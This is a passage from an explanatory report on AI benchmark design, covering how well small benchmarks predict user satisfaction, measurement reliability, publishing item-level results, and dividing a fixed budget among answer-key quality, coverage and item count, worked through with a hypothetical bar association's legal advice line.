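The 100 chosen items beat the full set by 2.6 percentage points, or about half a pair out of 21. Even this comparison may favour the chosen items, because Gan and colleagues selected them using benchmark results from all 18 models, including the two whose order the regression had to predict. They also tried six subset sizes, and 100 gave the best result. The study gives reasonable evidence that a small, varied set can predict satisfaction about as well as a huge one, but not that it predicts better. It also shows that learned weights can make predictions worse, as they did for random items.

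A larger experiment suggests that seven models are too few to learn reliable weights. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used results from more than 4,000 text models and found that simple reweighting needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty models could be enough, but only if the evaluator knew in advance which twenty to use. With enough data, reweighting raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 54% to 78% in one test on models with at least 70 billion parameters. However, the preferences came from reward models rather than people.

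Satisfaction may also be the wrong measure. In Gan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 56% of the steps in tasks such as booking a flight, compared with 37% for Qwen3-Omni, but users of Qwen3-Omni were slightly more satisfied. Callers to the advice line might likewise prefer a fluent, confident answer that is legally wrong. The association should therefore test its claim about correct answers against the lawyers' grades and record callers' satisfaction separately.

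### Small numbers of systems and items

A correlation between two benchmarks is calculated from one data point per system, however many items each benchmark contains. The table shows the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.85, assuming the systems are unrelated.

| Systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.75 to 0.91 |

Seven systems are too few to tell whether the benchmark predicts well or poorly. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models in simulated societies, reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with results on three forecasting tests, each based on four to six models. With four models, the confidence interval for even a 0.95 correlation would extend below zero. Pooling the three comparisons gave a correlation of 0.73, which would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.009).

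Having few items causes a different problem, because random error in the scores pulls correlations towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the systems' true accuracies typically differ from their average of 81% by 5 points, and their mistakes are unrelated. A 300-item test then has a reliability of 0.83, and a 30-item test 0.33. If the true correlation between two abilities is 0.9, two 300-item tests of them will correlate at about 0.75, and two 30-item tests at about 0.29. Someone who saw only the 0.29 might conclude that two good tests of legal reasoning measured different things. Measurement error can also produce false discriminant evidence, since a short law test will correlate weakly with a mathematics test even if both measure the same general ability.

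An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square-root term, but the division also magnifies any error in the estimate. With two 30-item tests, the error would roughly triple. Small test sets therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on correlations, such as lawyers' judgments of which skill each item requires.

### Publishing item-level results

Few builders can test hundreds of systems themselves, but they can pool results if everyone publishes each system's response and score on each item. The analyses by Kearns and by Paquin and Jain were possible only because the Open LLM Leaderboard had released such data. The leaderboard's main table gave only an overall score for BIG-Bench Hard, so Kearns had to calculate the 19 task scores from the raw results.

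*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 items. One of its examples is a deduction task from bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark. In a typical item, a model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must name what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped items that the same models tended to get right, the groups largely followed the answer word. One group contained only items with the answer "sheep", and another contained almost only items with the answer "wolf". Scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, a pattern that nobody could have discovered from total scores.

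The main objection to publishing items is that they may end up in training data. The paper responds that developers can filter out items they know about, and that builders can hold some items back, restrict access to approved researchers or delay publication. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, so a builder with a small private test has good reason to be cautious. The association could publish each item's code, subject and format, and every system's score on it, while keeping the wording and answers private. Other researchers could then calculate correlations and look for differential item functioning, but they would need the wording to find out why an item produced odd results.

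## Dividing a fixed budget between quality, size and coverage

Most dataset builders have to pay for accurate answer keys, broad coverage and a large number of items out of one budget. To divide it sensibly, they need to know how much wrong answers, gaps in coverage and too few items would each distort a score.

### Bias and variance

Imagine that a builder made the same kind of test many times, with new items each time, and ran one system on all of them. Bias is the distance between the average of those scores and the system's true accuracy. Variance measures how widely the scores spread around their own average. Together they make up the total error:

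mean squared error = bias² + variance

The square root of this sum is the typical error of a single test. Adding items reduces only the variance, while correcting answer keys and sampling the whole domain mainly reduce the bias.

Suppose the bar association opens an advice line for small businesses and has $60,000 to build a test for it. Common tasks, such as checking a standard contract, make up 70% of the work, and rare ones the other 30%. A system would get 90% of the common tasks and 60% of the rare ones right, so its true score is 81%. The association can buy expert items at $300 each or cheap items at $30 each.

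| Design | Items | Wrong keys | Average score | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expert items, common tasks only | 200 | 1% | 89.1% | +8.1 points | 2.2 points | 8.4 points |
| B: cheap items, all tasks | 2,000 | 12% | 71.3% | −9.7 points | 1.0 point | 9.8 points |
| C: expert items, all tasks | 200 | 1% | 80.2% | −0.8 points | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |

The average scores assume that the system's answers never match a wrong key.

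Design C is by far the best, although its score varies more from test to test than A's or B's. Doubling the budget would lower its typical error to 2.2 points. The same money would lower A's error only to 8.2 points and B's only to 9.7, because almost all of their error is bias.

Two biases can also nearly cancel for one system but not for another. If the association bought 2,000 cheap items on common tasks only, the system would score about 79%, two points below its true accuracy. But a system that was right on only 30% of the rare tasks would also score 79%, seven points above its true accuracy of 72%.

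### What items have cost

The invented prices fall within the range that builders have paid. At the cheap end, Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 language items would cost over $1 million. They allowed one minute to write each item and 45 seconds for each of its ten labels. At $15 an hour, that is about $2.10 per item, or $2.40 per usable item after discarding the 10% on which they assumed annotators would disagree. In the 2021 trial described earlier, crowdworkers trained with expert feedback wrote reading questions for about $4 each.

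Expert items cost about a hundred times as much. GPQA's cost about $220 each. Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI, or $200 for each of its 2,500 questions. That excludes the cost of review and later repairs. Epoch AI's Tier 4 meeting offered $7,500 per problem for the hardest mathematics.

Prices for complex tasks may be higher still. Mechanize, a company that sells tasks for training AI models, predicts in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that AI labs will soon spend a few thousand dollars on each task. It argues that cheap tasks waste the expensive computing time used to train on them. The figure is a seller's forecast for training tasks, not a record of what anyone has paid for test items.

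Saving $200 on an item by accepting a less reliable answer key also makes little sense when a test is expensive to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of testing one AI agent on PaperBench at about $9,500. Agents on PaperBench try to replicate 20 research papers, so each item costs about $475 per run. Running 200 such items once would cost $95,000, more than the association's whole budget for building its test.

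### Detecting a gap between two systems

Now suppose the association's managers only want to know which of two systems is better. The better one leads by two points, and the systems get different results on 10% of the items.

On Design B, the wrong keys shrink the gap to 1.76 points on average. With 2,000 items, the paired-comparison formula gives a standard error of 0.71 points, so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. On Design C, the gap is 1.98 points, but with 200 items the standard error is 2.2 points, so the gap is about 0.9 standard errors. The chance of detecting a significant difference is 70% with B and 14% with C.

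Design B was the worst for estimating accuracy, but it is the best for comparing the two systems because the same wrong answer keys lower both scores. Each score is biased by nearly ten points, but the gap between them is off by only a quarter of a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the association would need about 2,530 cheap items, costing $76,000, or about 2,000 expert items, costing $600,000.

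Design A has only 200 items, so it has the same problem as C. It would also miss any improvement on rare tasks. A system that gained 6.7 points on those tasks and nothing on the others would be two points better overall, but its score on A would not change.

The association therefore has to decide what it wants to claim before it divides the money. It needs low bias to claim that a system answers 81% of questions correctly. If it wants to claim that one system is better than another, a bias that affects both equally is acceptable, but it needs many items.

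### One label or several

Many builders collect several labels for each item and treat the majority answer as correct. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, compared this with spending the same money on more items with one label each. They proved that, for tasks with two possible answers and a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is more likely to identify the better of two systems.

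Let q be the chance that one label is correct. The expected gap between the systems shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1, because each wrong label gives the point to the wrong system. Taking the majority of three labels makes the gap larger by a factor of

1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many items reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which always helps more. If 88% of single labels are correct, majority voting raises that to 96% but makes the gap only 21% larger.

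This reasoning leaves out the cost of obtaining the items. If 88% of labels are correct, three labels per item are better than one when writing an item costs more than about 3.3 times as much as labelling it once. Under Bowman and Dahl's assumptions, writing takes only 1.3 times as long as labelling, so one label would be better. A legal problem that takes half an hour to write and five minutes to answer would justify three. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for builders who need an exact accuracy figure, and they recommend collecting several labels for a small pilot sample to find unclear instructions. Their proof covers only tasks with two possible answers.

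### When wrong keys favour one system

Wrong keys cancel out only if they lower both systems' scores by about the same amount. If the weaker system matched 15% of Design B's wrong keys, for instance because it had seen them in training, and the better system matched none, the measured gap would disappear.

Answer-key errors can also concentrate on the items that separate the systems. Suppose a test has two options per item, only the better system is right on 6% of items, and only the weaker one is right on 4%. If the keys are correct for 75% of the first group and 90% of the second, the weaker system scores 0.2 percentage points higher. Dorner and Hardt's proof rules this out by assuming that keys are at least as accurate for the first group as for the second.

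That assumption is reasonable while the people writing the keys know more than the systems. It becomes doubtful once the systems know more, because the better system may be right on the items the writers got wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the keys of a two-option test are 88% correct, and two systems with true accuracies of 90% and 92% are both right wherever the key is right. Each system loses a point only when it correctly disagrees with a wrong key, so the weaker system scores 98% and the stronger one 96%.

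A test with a cheap, error-prone answer key can become less trustworthy as systems improve, even if nobody changes an item. When Dorner and colleagues replaced MMLU's answer key with the answers of Llama 3 70B, a model with 79% accuracy, the order of the ten leading models changed substantially.

The association can protect a comparison from errors in the answer keys without checking every key. Items on which both systems give the same answer cannot affect the gap between their scores, so experts need to check only the items on which the systems disagree. If the systems disagree on 12% of items and an expert check costs $200, checking adds an average of $24 per item. The budget then buys about 1,100 items instead of 2,000, and the two-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors instead of 2.5. The association would have to repeat this work for each new pair of systems.

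### Correcting a large set with a checked sample

Mixed designs buy many cheap items and have experts check a random sample of them. Statisticians call one family of these methods prediction-powered inference. The evaluator scores the system on all the items using the cheap keys, then uses the checked items to estimate how far off those scores are:

corrected score = cheap score on unchecked items + (expert score − cheap score on checked items)

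Suppose the association buys 1,400 cheap items and has experts check 90 of them at $200 each, which uses up the $60,000. The system scores 71% on the 1,310 unchecked items. On the checked ones, it scores 70% with the original keys and 80% with the experts' keys. The corrected score is 71 + (80 − 70) = 81%.

The sample has to be random, because checking only the items the system failed would find only the errors that lowered its score. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) explains that, with a random sample, the correction removes bias however poor the cheap keys are. Poor keys still make the estimate less precise, and can make the simple formula worse than using the checked items alone. A weighted average of the corrected score and the expert score avoids this, because it can give the cheap keys less weight when they are uninformative.

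In the example, the 90 checked items alone would give a standard error of 4.1 points. The simple correction lowers it to 3.4, and the best weighting lowers it to 2.8. The table shows other ways to divide the $60,000. The last column gives the size of the two-point gap, measured in standard errors and calculated with the original cheap keys.

| Design | Typical error in accuracy | Two-point gap, in standard errors |
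|---|---|---|
| B: 2,000 cheap items, no checks | 9.8 points | 2.5 |
| 1,400 cheap items, 90 checks | 2.8 points | 2.1 |
| 1,000 cheap items, 150 checks | 2.3 points | 1.8 |
| 600 cheap items, 210 checks | 2.1 points | 1.4 |
| C: 200 expert items | 2.9 points | 0.9 |

With 90 checks, the mixed design estimates accuracy about as well as C and compares systems nearly as well as B. If the association needs to make both kinds of claim, this design is the best use of its money at these prices. The calculation assumes that the association knows the best weighting, which it would have to estimate from the same small sample.

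Cheap items cannot replace expert checks entirely. Dorner and colleagues proved that even with unlimited cheap items, each expert check is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) checks made without them, where ρ is the correlation between cheap and expert scores on the same items. The limit is 2.4 for the system with 81% accuracy. It falls to 1.4 for a system with 95% accuracy on the same items, because most of that system's apparent failures are errors in the keys. The limit cannot exceed 2 if the cheap scores are right less often than the system is. The proof covers scores from crowdworkers as well as from AI judges. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, AI judges made each expert check worth less than two, except when strong models judged a much weaker one.

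Another method estimates how often a cheap scorer accepts right and wrong answers, then uses those rates to adjust the total. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two rates in a statistical test that limits false alarms. Choi and colleagues calculated when this approach saves money with AI judges. In the six model pairings where it could reduce human checks, it saved money only if a check cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. An expert check at $200 costs far more than any of these break-even prices, so the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones should matter more to the association than the judge's cost.

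Checking a sample also shows how accurate the keys are. *TamilEOT* (2026), a test of whether a system can tell when a telephone speaker has finished talking, estimates from 197 checked clips that 97.1% of its labels are correct. Label accuracy was 99.3% on the 62.3% of the test where two sources of labels agreed, and 93.5% on the rest. The best model scored 86.1%, so better labels would have improved the test little. One listener did all the checking and got three clips wrong. These errors came to light because all seven labellers had agreed on a different label from the listener's. The association should likewise have a second expert examine any check that overturns a key on which everyone else agreed.

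### Paying for replacements

The budget also has to cover replacements, because items leak and systems improve. Suppose someone posts 40 items online and a system learns all the answers. On a 200-item test, the system's score rises from 81% to about 85%. On a 2,000-item test, it rises by less than half a point. Replacing the 40 items would cost $12,000 at the expert price and $1,200 at the cheap price. If the whole set leaks, either design costs $60,000 to replace.

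The association could keep $20,000 in reserve and start with 133 expert items instead of 200. This would raise Design C's typical error from 2.9 to about 3.5 points, and the reserve would pay for 67 new items later. To replace leaked items, the association needs new ones of similar difficulty from the same population. If the test saturates, the association needs harder items, which will probably cost more than $300 each. It could draw them from the rare tasks, as long as it still weights the results by each kind of task's share of the work.

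New items also make it harder to compare scores over time. If the association replaced all 200 items, the same system's scores on the old and new tests would typically differ by about four points by chance alone. Running several systems on both versions would show whether the new version was easier. Replacing a quarter of the items each year would keep most of the test the same from year to year, but any leaked items should be replaced first.
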